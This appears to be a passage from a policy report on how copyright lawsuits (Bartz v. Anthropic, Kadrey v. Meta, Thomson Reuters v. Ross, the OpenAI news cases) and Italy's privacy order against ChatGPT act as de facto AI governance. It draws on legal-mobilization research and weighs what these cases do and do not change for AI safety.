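Money that a group spends on lawyers can't be spent on organising, an effect Barnes calls crowding out. Litigation can also become a habit, because each judgment leaves questions for another case, and a group that has built up precedents and expert witnesses has more reason to sue again than to start lobbying. Barnes borrows a comparison from the political scientist Gordon Silverstein, who likens this to Scrabble, where the first player can go in any direction but later players have to build on the words already on the board.

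Lawsuits do not always have these drawbacks. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) won a Supreme Court case in 1923 that helped it secure foundation money for its later legal work. Congress largely replaced lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a compensation fund financed by a tax on the vaccines. Barnes points out that lobbying for a law is expensive and can provoke a backlash too. A lawsuit's drawbacks therefore have to be compared with those of whatever the group would have done instead.

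The sociologist Catherine Albiston answered NeJaime in *The Dark Side of Litigation as a Social Movement Strategy* (2011), arguing that litigation can weaken a movement even when it succeeds, for instance by narrowing its aims to what a court can grant. NeJaime's *The Legal Mobilization Dilemma* cites her discussion of the radical flank effect, in which a radical group can improve or worsen how people see a moderate one. A demand that a court destroy a developer's models might make a law on safety testing look modest by comparison, or it might persuade legislators that everyone who wants to restrain AI is unreasonable.

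Lawyers and their clients may also want different things. Derrick Bell, who had worked on school desegregation for the NAACP's legal arm, described the problem in *Serving Two Masters* (1976). Civil rights lawyers kept pressing for racially balanced schools after many of the Black parents they represented had come to care more about the quality of teaching. The lawyers and the donors who paid them were sincerely committed to integration, but the parents had little control over the cases brought in their name.

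NeJaime notes that a lawsuit lets individuals speak for a whole group and bind its other members, without the recognition a legislature gives to a group's representatives. Even the group's leading organisations may be unable to stop them. Gay rights groups discouraged the federal challenge to California's ban on same-sex marriage because they thought it too risky, but it went ahead. In a class action over AI training, a novelist who wants no model trained on her books at any price may find that the lawyers have negotiated a payment. She can usually opt out of the settlement, but she can't easily make the rest of the class refuse it.

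Cummings (2018) compared older campaigns with recent ones on labour, immigration, racial justice and other causes. Lawyers in the recent campaigns were generally more accountable to the people they represented and combined lawsuits with other tactics. Yet the results were similar to those of the older campaigns, with legal success and some real change but also weak implementation, organised opposition and disputes within the movement. The comparison, which Cummings acknowledges was not systematic, suggests that better lawyering won't remove all of these problems.

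### Comparing lawsuits with insurance schemes

Most of this research follows one campaign at a time. Barnes and Thomas Burke instead compared different ways the United States compensates people for injury. Some injured people have to sue and prove that a particular defendant was at fault, while others claim from a social insurance programme that pays without assigning blame. If litigation itself affects politics, the two arrangements should produce different kinds of political conflict even though they serve the same purpose.

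Disputes over insurance programmes were often fierce at first, but long periods of relative peace followed. Lawsuits caused more lasting divisions, including within each side. Plaintiffs with strong cases wanted to keep the chance of a large jury award, while those with weaker cases preferred a scheme of regular payments. Companies that had found ways to limit their liability were content with the system, but those paying the most wanted Congress to replace it. In some areas, Congress could not form a majority for reform even when most experts and the courts themselves asked it to act.

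AI copyright suits could easily produce the same divisions. Authors who registered their books in time can claim statutory damages, while those who did not might do better under a collective licence. A developer that has already bought licences might welcome a strict rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Barnes cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds outside injury compensation. If it does, the suits may make it harder for Congress to pass even a law on copyright, and it is not clear that they would help it pass one on safety.

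### Who gets to shape the rules

The central idea of Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is that a company that is often in court can plan for future cases. The paper distinguishes repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, from one-shotters, such as accident victims and divorcing couples. Repeat players know the procedure, employ specialists, and can withstand losing individual cases. They also care about the rule a case will produce as well as the money at stake.

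One-shotters and repeat players can therefore both gain by settling. A one-shotter has no further use for a good precedent and will usually give up the chance of one for a larger payment, which a repeat player will make to avoid a bad precedent. Repeat players will also fight hard in cases likely to produce a good precedent. Galanter cites car manufacturers that could afford to spend $40,000 of their lawyers' time on a dispute with a dealer that they could have settled for $10,000. The US government was also selective about which cases it fought. It appealed only about a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

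Repeat players, the parties that litigate often, give good settlements to people with strong claims, so judges never get to make rules from those claims. Over time, the law comes to reflect the cases that repeat players chose to fight. A plaintiff can therefore get a good settlement and still leave the law worse for the next person who sues.

Galanter presented all this as conjecture, and researchers still dispute how much of it is true. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that many studies confirm repeat players' relative success. *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing matters. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because much of the research compares organisations with individuals. Organisations are usually richer as well as more experienced, so their success may owe more to money than to repeat play.

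AI developers are repeat players, since OpenAI faced a dozen suits in the New York litigation alone. But so are many of their opponents in copyright cases. A record company has thousands of songs to protect and expects to meet other developers in court, so it also has reason to fight for a favorable rule. Galanter's imbalance is much greater when a bereaved family sues over a chatbot's conversations with their child. The family will probably never sue an AI company again, and may badly need the money. If his account is right, developers should find it easier to avoid precedents on injury than on copying.

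Settlements may also have more influence than they do in this simple model. Galanter notes that they can work rather like precedents when lawyers share information about them, as lawyers did in car accident cases. Lawyers for other authors can use the widely reported payment of $3,000 a book as a starting figure.

### The case for calling it regulation

Solow-Niederman applies these concerns to AI. Her essay covers fourteen suits over generative AI filed by October 2023 and describes two ways such cases regulate. A judge who decides one dispute creates a rule for later ones, and companies change their behaviour because of what they expect judges to do. Fair use gives judges particular freedom to make such rules.

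In her view, a real dispute forces a judge to consider what a company did to particular people, instead of speculating about the future of work. It can also attract political attention. Karla Ortiz, an artist who had sued Stability AI, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and the Authors Guild accompanied its suit with an open letter signed by thousands of writers. Even a claim that fails in court can alert officials who have the power to address the problem.

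Litigation can also extract information that legislators need. If a case showed that a company had never tested its training data for a certain kind of bias, legislators might decide to require such tests. But Solow-Niederman gives an example in which a company avoided disclosure. When a radio host sued OpenAI for libel, the company tried to move the case to federal court, where the judge ordered it to name the members of its corporate entity. OpenAI withdrew its request and let the case return to state court, so the information never came out. Briker argues more generally, in *The Anatomy of Social Movement Litigation*, that procedural rules both create and limit what movements can gain outside court from a case.

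But an unusual case can produce a bad general rule. The photo agency Getty Images illustrated its complaint against Stability AI with a generated picture of footballers whose limbs bent and merged unnaturally, beneath a blurred version of Getty's watermark. The picture's ugliness might influence a judge, though it has nothing to do with infringement. The watermark is relevant mainly to a trademark claim, which most other plaintiffs do not have.

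Solow-Niederman was especially concerned about the *Ross Intelligence* case, which began before ChatGPT existed. She feared that a ruling about a search tool trained on legal summaries would influence cases about chatbots trained on much broader data. Because the appeals court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, later judges may read its September 2026 decision narrowly. Developers and their lawyers still have to take it seriously until other appeals courts rule.

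Her other objection was that too few people were shaping the law. Many of the early plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies, and most of the cases were in one court district in northern California. She wanted more cases, from a wider range of plaintiffs and places, and she wanted the first judges to rule narrowly. There are now far more cases, but a dozen of the most important have ended up before a single judge in New York. More copyright suits would also do little about the ill-suited precedents that worry her, because even a hundred of them can settle questions about copying without producing a rule about dangerous models.

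### Companies are not movements

Most research on legal mobilization concerns people with little power who want to change society, but many of the plaintiffs suing AI developers are record companies, publishers and newspapers protecting their revenue. A record company has no grassroots supporters to inspire, and accepting a good licensing deal doesn't betray its cause, because the deal may be what it wanted from the start. The benefits McCann and NeJaime describe are therefore less likely in these cases, and Galanter's account of strategic settlement probably applies better.

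Rosenberg's theory may also underestimate how much copyright suits change developers' conduct, at least where copying is concerned. An order that one company pay another is much easier to enforce than *Brown*, which required thousands of hostile officials to reorganise their schools.

Some plaintiffs are closer to a movement. The Authors Guild has members and a political programme, and parents who sue over harm to their children often campaign as well. People whose main concern is catastrophic risk are mostly absent from the copyright cases. If those cases strengthen any organisations, these will probably be groups of writers and artists, and safety will benefit only if those groups choose to work on it.

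### Six predictions

A distortion occurs when a poorly fitting legal claim changes conduct, information or political attention in a way that leaves safety-relevant governance worse than it would have been. A suit that has no effect on safety is therefore not a distortion, even though it fails to help. This would be the case if a developer paid for pirated books and went on testing its models exactly as before. The suit would become a distortion if the developer dismissed its safety testers to cover the payment.

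Payments sometimes reduce the harm that led to a suit. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. They raised their prices to cover the cost, and higher prices discourage smoking. This worked because the cost fell on the dangerous product, whereas the amount a developer pays over copyright doesn't necessarily rise with the danger of its model.

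The research supports six predictions about AI lawsuits, and each could turn out well or badly for safety.

| Prediction | What would count as help | What would count as distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Developers settle before a court can set an unwelcome precedent. | The terms require safer development, or the price deters careless conduct. | The settlement buries evidence of danger, or ends a case that would have established a useful duty. |
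| Remedies pay plaintiffs and leave the risk in place. | The cost falls on dangerous conduct, so companies do less of it. | Companies take the money from testing or security. |
| Plaintiffs gain leverage from the evidence they obtain. | Regulators or researchers learn of failures they can act on. | Companies stop recording or publishing safety information for fear of having to hand it over. |
| Attention goes to harms that the law can name. | Hearings about copying lead legislators to ask about testing and records. | Copying takes up time that legislators would have spent on safety. |
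| Lawsuits create alliances. | Groups that met through litigation support a safety law together. | A coalition gives up safety provisions in return for payments to its members. |
| Developers and their allies fight back. | The conflict wins wider support for safety rules, or developers accept such rules in exchange for certainty. | Developers obtain legal protection that also weakens safety rules. |

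Several of these predictions would come true in a weak form even if the theories were wrong. Most American civil suits settle, so a series of settlements would not by itself support Galanter. Better evidence would be that developers settled where they expected to lose on an important principle and kept fighting where they expected to win. Similarly, legislators might have neglected AI safety even if nobody had sued over copyright. To show that the copyright dispute distorted political attention, one would need to find a safety bill that lost its support, or its place on the agenda, because of it.

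Attributing backlash to lawsuits requires the same care, because technology companies would lobby against regulation even without copyright suits. The political scientist Alison Gash, whose work Barnes describes, found that prominent lawsuits over same-sex marriage met more resistance than obscure family court proceedings over adoption by same-sex couples, though social conservatives objected to both. Her finding offers one way to separate backlash against lawsuits from lobbying that would happen anyway. If AI lawsuits cause a backlash of their own, it should be strongest where the cases are most conspicuous, and it should be aimed at the laws the plaintiffs used.

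## How copyright suits set rules for AI developers

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is an early test of two of these predictions: that developers settle before a court can set an unwelcome precedent, and that remedies compensate plaintiffs without removing the risk. Three authors sued in August 2024, and the case reached final judgment in under two years. Other copyright cases may make AI developers pay for different conduct, including training itself.

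### How Anthropic got its books

Judge Alsup's 2025 fair use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal.) describes how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021, soon after the company was founded, one of its co-founders downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

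The company later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

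Anthropic had hired Turvey and approached publishers months before the authors sued, so their suit can't explain why the company started looking for lawful copies. The general threat of litigation probably explains it, since authors had been suing OpenAI and Meta since 2023. This is de facto governance at an early stage, because a company changed how it acquired books out of worry about a rule that no court had yet applied to AI training.

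### A split ruling

On 23 June 2025 Alsup divided Anthropic's copying into three uses and judged each separately.

Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He compared it to a person reading many books and then writing something new, and said it would be unthinkable to charge readers each time they drew on a book they remembered. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorized the plaintiffs' books. But Anthropic's filters stopped Claude from giving users the text, and the plaintiffs did not allege otherwise. He said the case would be different if the output had been infringing.

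Scanning the printed books was also fair use, on the narrower ground that each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow.

Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that downloading the books was excused because it did so to train models. Alsup disagreed because the company had kept even books it had decided never to train on. Buying a copy later would not cancel its liability for the theft, though it might reduce the damages.

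The authors also argued that Anthropic deprived them of licence fees for training. Alsup accepted that a market for such licences could develop, but held that copyright does not entitle authors to exploit that market. Under his ruling, a developer has to pay for a copy of a book but not for training on it, and the author earns nothing if the developer buys that copy second-hand.

### From class certification to $1.5 billion

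On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class for the piracy claims, according to drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025), which quotes the trade magazine The Bookseller. Three authors now represented the owners of hundreds of thousands of works. The final list had 482,460, all registered with the US Copyright Office early enough to qualify for statutory damages.

| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
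|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

A trial would have decided where in that range the damages fell, and evidence that Anthropic knew the books were pirated would have supported a finding of wilfulness. The authors also faced risks, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the class certification and a very large award might have exceeded constitutional limits. The two sides signed an outline agreement in August 2025.

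Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records claims for 91.3% of the listed works. Owners of 1,802 works validly opted out by the deadline. She cut the lawyers' fee from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. After fees and expected costs, roughly $2,855 remains for each listed work, which the author and publisher often share. Owners who claimed may get somewhat more, because the plan divides the money among valid claims. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

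Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, including copying for training. Anthropic can keep the scanned books and its models. Class members can still sue over anything Claude's output reproduces, and over any conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

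Some class members asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to make Anthropic delete its models, credit its sources in Claude's answers, or stop training on scanned books. She replied that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available through it. The objectors were largely complaining about the models, but the surviving claim was about the files in two pirated collections. Anthropic had told the court that no part of those collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

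The outcome fits Galanter's account of repeat players quite well. Anthropic paid to end the part of the case it was likely to lose and kept a favourable ruling on training, since the authors gave up their chance to appeal it when they settled. That ruling does not bind other courts, as Silicon Canals points out, but other developers can cite it. Still, a company facing theoretical damages of $72 billion would have wanted to settle even if it cared nothing about precedent.

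### What the price changes and what it leaves alone

Anthropic's settlement looked dangerous when the company agreed to it, but a year later it was fairly easy to afford. In the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay, its revenue was $1.4 billion, less than the settlement. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, as Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The settlement equals 8.8% of that, or about eight days' revenue. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments that end in September 2027.

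Whether the price deters piracy depends on how much it costs to buy and scan a book instead. Alsup's ruling gives no cost per book, but Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of books, so $20 is a reasonable guess. A company that downloads a pirated copy pays nothing at first but risks paying $3,109 later, so downloading is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is below $20 ÷ $3,109, or about 0.6%.

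This overstates the deterrent, because Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies and the settlement paid for fewer than half a million works. Some of the files were duplicates, and many books were not registered in time or fell outside the class for other reasons. Spread over seven million files, the settlement comes to about $214 each, which raises the break-even chance to about 9%. A company that thought it had a one-in-eight chance of being made to pay would still do better to buy the books.

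The calculation also depends on speed. Anthropic had its first pirated books about three years before it began buying in bulk. A start-up racing its rivals might think a three-year head start is worth $1.5 billion, especially if it doesn't have to pay until it is rich. The settlement probably deters start-ups less than it deters established companies, which have money to lose and can wait for books to be delivered.

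The same calculation shows what the price does not affect. Under Alsup's ruling, and assuming that the model's output copies nobody's book, a developer faces roughly these costs:

| Decision | Extra copyright cost |
|---|---|
| Download a pirated book that qualifies for damages | $3,109 × the chance of having to pay |
| Buy and scan a used copy | About $20 |
| Train another model on the bought copy | $0 |
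| Train a more capable model on the same books | $0 |
| Release a model without testing it for dangerous abilities | $0 |

The expected bill is the number of qualifying pirated works multiplied by the chance of having to pay and the price per work. It does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A company that downloaded the same books and never trained anything would owe at least as much as one that used them to build a powerful system.

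There is no public evidence that Anthropic took the settlement money from testing or security. A fixed payment for past conduct does not make future safety tests more expensive, and it would matter mainly to a company short of cash.

Copyright suits may also have the small benefit of pushing developers to keep better records. A company that has to destroy certain files and prove that it bought others needs to know what it holds and who has copied it. Alsup found that hundreds of engineers could use Anthropic's library and that it lacked internal controls on access. However, better records of books would not protect a model from theft or reveal what the model can do.

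### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria decided a similar case in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about piracy. He thought the downloading had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, and since training was highly transformative, the downloading was too. Under this approach, a developer could owe nothing for pirating a book, so its estimate of the risk depends partly on which judge it expects to get.

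The judges also disagreed about market dilution. In Chhabria's version of the theory, training on good books makes a model better at writing books, and people then use it to produce huge numbers of them in a tiny fraction of the time a human author needs. The new books would take sales and attention from human authors even if they copied nobody's words, so fewer people would find it worthwhile to write.

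Alsup had compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing authors. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because one person with a model can generate countless books. He expected the harm to vary by author and genre. AI-generated mysteries would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep talented new mystery writers from being noticed. Romances, spy novels and gardening guides seemed to him more vulnerable to competition than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

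The dilution theory is difficult to prove. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world in which developers train models without copyrighted books, not a world without language models. The authors would have needed evidence on whether Llama could write competing books, which of their titles those books would compete with, how many sales they would lose, and how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted works. They did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert had found no noticeable effect on the authors' sales after the release of Llama 3, and they had no data to rebut this.

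Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta on training, but said that training on copyrighted books without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. His ruling binds only the thirteen authors. It also left open their claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

A dilution rule would depend more on what AI systems do in the world than Alsup's rule does. It would make training more expensive for developers whose models are better able to replace writers. But lost book sales are a poor measure of danger. The developer of a model that wrote poor novels but effective malware would owe authors very little. Chhabria mentioned that a developer could configure a model so that it cannot produce book-length text. A developer might do this to reduce its liability, and it might protect novelists, but it would do little to prevent short, dangerous answers.

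Losing such a case would not necessarily stop a developer. Chhabria explained that a defendant who loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence, and has to stop only if it is "unwilling or unable to pay". Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years, and Chhabria thought it ridiculous to suggest that copyright rulings would stop the technology. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a summary of the decision, notes that he also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would harm the public interest.

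### The *Ross* appeal

Unlike Claude or Llama, Ross Intelligence's search tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to copy. To teach the software which passages answered which questions, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. The drafters based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that the copying of 2,243 headnotes was so close that no reasonable juror could deny it.

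On 29 September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the appeals court, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had used them for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's, hoping to compete directly with it. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched.

The opinion notes that Ross's software was not generative and created no new expression. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court deliberately emphasized this point, but copyright lawyers expect litigants in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. A chatbot developer can argue that its product has many uses besides replacing a newspaper, though the newspaper can respond that replacing it is still one of those uses.

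The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, took a broader view of market harm. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he thought it enough that Ross's copying affected a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular, since anyone who copies without permission has by definition not paid for it. If courts applied Bibas's view to chatbots, developers would have to pay to train on copyrighted work even where no reader had stopped buying the original.

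Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the appeals court for misapplying merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Headnotes often closely restate a judge's own point. If short factual summaries like these are easier to own, copyright holders can charge for more of the information used in training, in other fields as well as legal research.

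Ross, a legal search start-up with three founders, had closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it, and it blamed the cost of the case. It closed before a court had decided whether it had broken the law, and by the time of the appeal it had little to gain or lose. Anthropic, a much larger company, paid $1.5 billion and kept growing.

### The motions in the OpenAI case

Judge Stein in New York now has more evidence to consider than either California judge had. The news publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduced some of their articles almost word for word, and the plaintiffs got access to millions of ChatGPT conversations, partly to look for examples. In *Bartz* nobody alleged infringing output, and in *Kadrey* experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

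Stein also has to follow different precedents, because New York is in the Second Circuit, the territory of a different appeals court. Alsup and Chhabria both discussed that court's decisions, which give each side something to use:

- In *Texaco* (1994), it ruled against an oil company whose scientists copied journal articles for their files, and it counted the licence fees that publishers had lost.
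- In *Bill Graham Archives* (2006), it refused to count lost fees where the use was transformative.
- In *Google Books* (2015), it allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets.
- In *Hachette* (2024), it inferred harm to publishers without sales data, because the Internet Archive had offered readers complete copies of their books.

The publishers in New York can point to a real licensing market, since OpenAI has bought licences from several news companies. The writers who sued in *Kadrey* had never licensed a book for training. Whether the existence of a market helps the publishers depends largely on whether Stein thinks training is more like the copying in *Texaco* or the transformative use in *Bill Graham*. The case also has a political side. According to Rijo, OpenAI quoted 20 of the outside briefs in its support, including one from the US government.

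Stein could follow Alsup and hold OpenAI liable only for how it acquired its data. He could find that training itself was not fair use, because of market dilution, lost licences or copied output. Or he could leave disputed facts to a jury. At the *Bartz* rate, settling over the 10.8 million works in the case would cost about $33.6 billion. Claims over news articles would presumably settle for much less than claims over books, but the figure helps explain why OpenAI would contest the legal principle instead of paying.

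### Who sells licences and who can buy them

Developers can avoid much of this risk by paying for licences in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times at least $20 million a year. Other licences came out of lawsuits. Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno a month later. Both record companies agreed to license music to the firms they had sued.

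Developers sign some licensing deals for reasons other than fear of litigation, such as access to today's news, well-organised files, or archives that are not on the open web. But a seller who could plausibly sue can ask for a higher price, and the buyer gets some legal protection along with the data.

Most of this money goes to owners of large catalogues, and individual authors have done less well. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year licence to an AI company. No company had asked any of the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* for a training licence, though all said they were open to granting one.

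Meta's experience shows why books are difficult to license. The head of its generative AI work discussed spending up to $100 million, and the company approached several major publishers. Some apparently ignored it, and only one proposed a price. Publishers often did not own the right to license books for training because individual authors had kept it, and no organisation sold those rights collectively.

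A few companies can afford to license books on the scale that training requires, but most can't. Alsup found that a developer using books for only a small fraction of its training text would still need hundreds of thousands of them. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 per book, a three-year licence for 300,000 books would cost $1.5 billion, which happens to equal the *Bartz* settlement. Buying and scanning the same number at $20 each would cost $6 million, which a well-funded start-up or a large university could afford.

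### Do licences entrench the largest companies?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that if developers must license what they train on, companies that already own large collections of data or can afford to buy access to them will dominate the field. Copyright would then strengthen the same technology companies that many of its defenders want to restrain. Anthropic made a related argument in *Bartz*, saying that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than it was worth and might force the company to stop dealing with them or abandon the technology.

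Publishers' and creators' groups reply that the licensing market already works. They point to the growing number of deals and argue that companies that pay for chips, electricity and engineers should pay for books too. Judge Alsup thought the evidence before him could support either side on whether such a market was practical. Judge Chhabria was more confident that developers who needed the books would find a way to pay for them.

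The *Kadrey* record supports both sides. Meta found that the rights were scattered and the publishers slow, but it gave up on licensing after confirming that Library Genesis already contained most of the works it was negotiating for. A licensing market is unlikely to develop while buyers can take the works for free, so the failed talks do not prove that licensing could never work. A collective licence with fees based on revenue would answer much of the objection about small companies, though somebody would have to set it up and authors would have to join.

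The Foundation's argument is strongest if courts require a licence for training itself. Alsup's ruling does not require one, so newcomers can buy used books instead, which is much cheaper. Companies that started early still have an advantage over newcomers, who have to pay from the beginning. The early companies could train on whatever they found while the law was unclear, and the *Bartz* settlement made Anthropic delete files but not models.

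Legal costs may favour large companies more than licence fees do. Ross would have had to pay lawyers even if it had eventually won. A clear rule, even a fairly strict one, could therefore be better for small developers than years of uncertainty, because only their largest competitors can afford long lawsuits.

### What concentration would mean for safety

Having fewer developers could make AI safer. A regulator with limited staff can examine four companies more thoroughly than forty. A small group may also find it easier to agree on testing standards or a slower pace, because each can see what the others are doing and worry less about an unknown rival. Fewer copies of highly capable models would give thieves fewer targets.

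Market concentration could also make AI more dangerous. Governments that depend on two or three suppliers may hesitate to punish them, and those suppliers will have more money for lobbying. A mistake in one widely used model would affect more people at once. Even a few companies can still race each other recklessly.

Copyright probably has little effect on concentration among the companies building the most capable models. Anyone trying to join them needs billions of dollars for computing, so a $6 million bill for used books is trivial, and even a $1.5 billion licensing bill would usually be less than the spending on chips. Copyright should affect small companies, non-profits and universities more. They are less likely to build the most dangerous systems and more likely to provide the outside scrutiny that safety requires, because researchers who can train their own models can study how dangerous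 behaviour arises without a developer's permission.

Fair use gives some of these researchers more protection. Chhabria wrote that where copying harms the market, the difference between running a business and doing academic work could matter a great deal. But a university still has to pay lawyers to make that argument, and a cautious one may decide not to train the model.

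## How privacy law has been used to govern AI

Copyright suits have mostly made AI developers pay for works they had already copied, but a privacy regulator can act while people are still using the product. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did so in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its emergency order made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks and led OpenAI to change the service across Europe. The Garante later fined OpenAI, but a court overturned the fine.

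### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards, including those of up to 440 Italians. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

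The order went well beyond the bug. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, lists four grounds:

- OpenAI had not properly told users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it did with that data.
- It had no legal ground for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13, so children could receive answers unsuited to their development.

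The third and fourth grounds come closest to safety, since they concern an unreliable product and possible injury to young users.

OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its executives met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before it could restore the service. The company reported on 28 April that it had completed those seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

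| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data in training, to non-users as well as users | Published a notice on its website |
| Let people object to that use | Added online forms for objecting and opting out |
| Correct false personal information, or delete it if correction is impossible | Offered a deletion form and said it was still researching correction |
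| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training | Relied on legitimate interests instead |
| Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a stronger age check by the end of May | Listed options, and in September chose an outside firm that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie |
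| Run an agreed publicity campaign in the main Italian media | Gave a newspaper interview, bought one day of newspaper advertisements and began a video |

Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe. Italy had about 1.8 million monthly users at the time, so a regulator responsible for a small part of the market had changed the product for the whole continent. This de facto governance took four weeks, whereas *Bartz v. Anthropic* took almost two years.

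The changes did less for safety. A child could get past the first age check by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI did not have to test its models for dangerous abilities. The investigation did produce some outside scrutiny. OpenAI told the Garante about its filters and the experts it had paid to look for harmful answers, though it had already published much of this. It also handed over its data protection impact assessment, a document in which a company is supposed to examine the risks to people before using their data. This assessment is privacy law's closest equivalent to testing before release, but OpenAI's first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

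### The fine and its annulment

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. The law firm Lewis Silkin breaks the fine down into €9 million for unlawful processing, €320,000 for failing to report the data breach to the Garante, and €5.68 million, almost two-fifths of the total, for disobeying the 2023 order about publicity. The Garante had not agreed to OpenAI's earlier campaign and thought it too brief to reach the public.

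OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, 2024). That implies revenue of a little over €750,000. But Lewis Silkin reports that the fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal ground for training on personal data before training began. It did not hold that such training is illegal, so another developer could avoid that breach by writing a suitable assessment in advance and then training exactly the same model.

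The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court published its reasoning on 28 May, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

The reasoning depends on the one-stop shop, the rule that gives a cross-border case to the authority where the company has its European base. A company with no European base can face every national authority at once, and OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT. It created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority did not recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante had already opened its formal case by then, but did not decide it for another eight months.

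The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had ended before the Irish authority took over. It classed the false statements about people as a continuing breach and sent that part of the case to the Irish authority. Judge Damiana Colla rejected the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion by the board of European data protection authorities, under which a case moves to the new lead authority at any time before a final decision. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which she read as including some finished ones. She also thought it illogical to make a court examine the nature of a breach before deciding who had jurisdiction.

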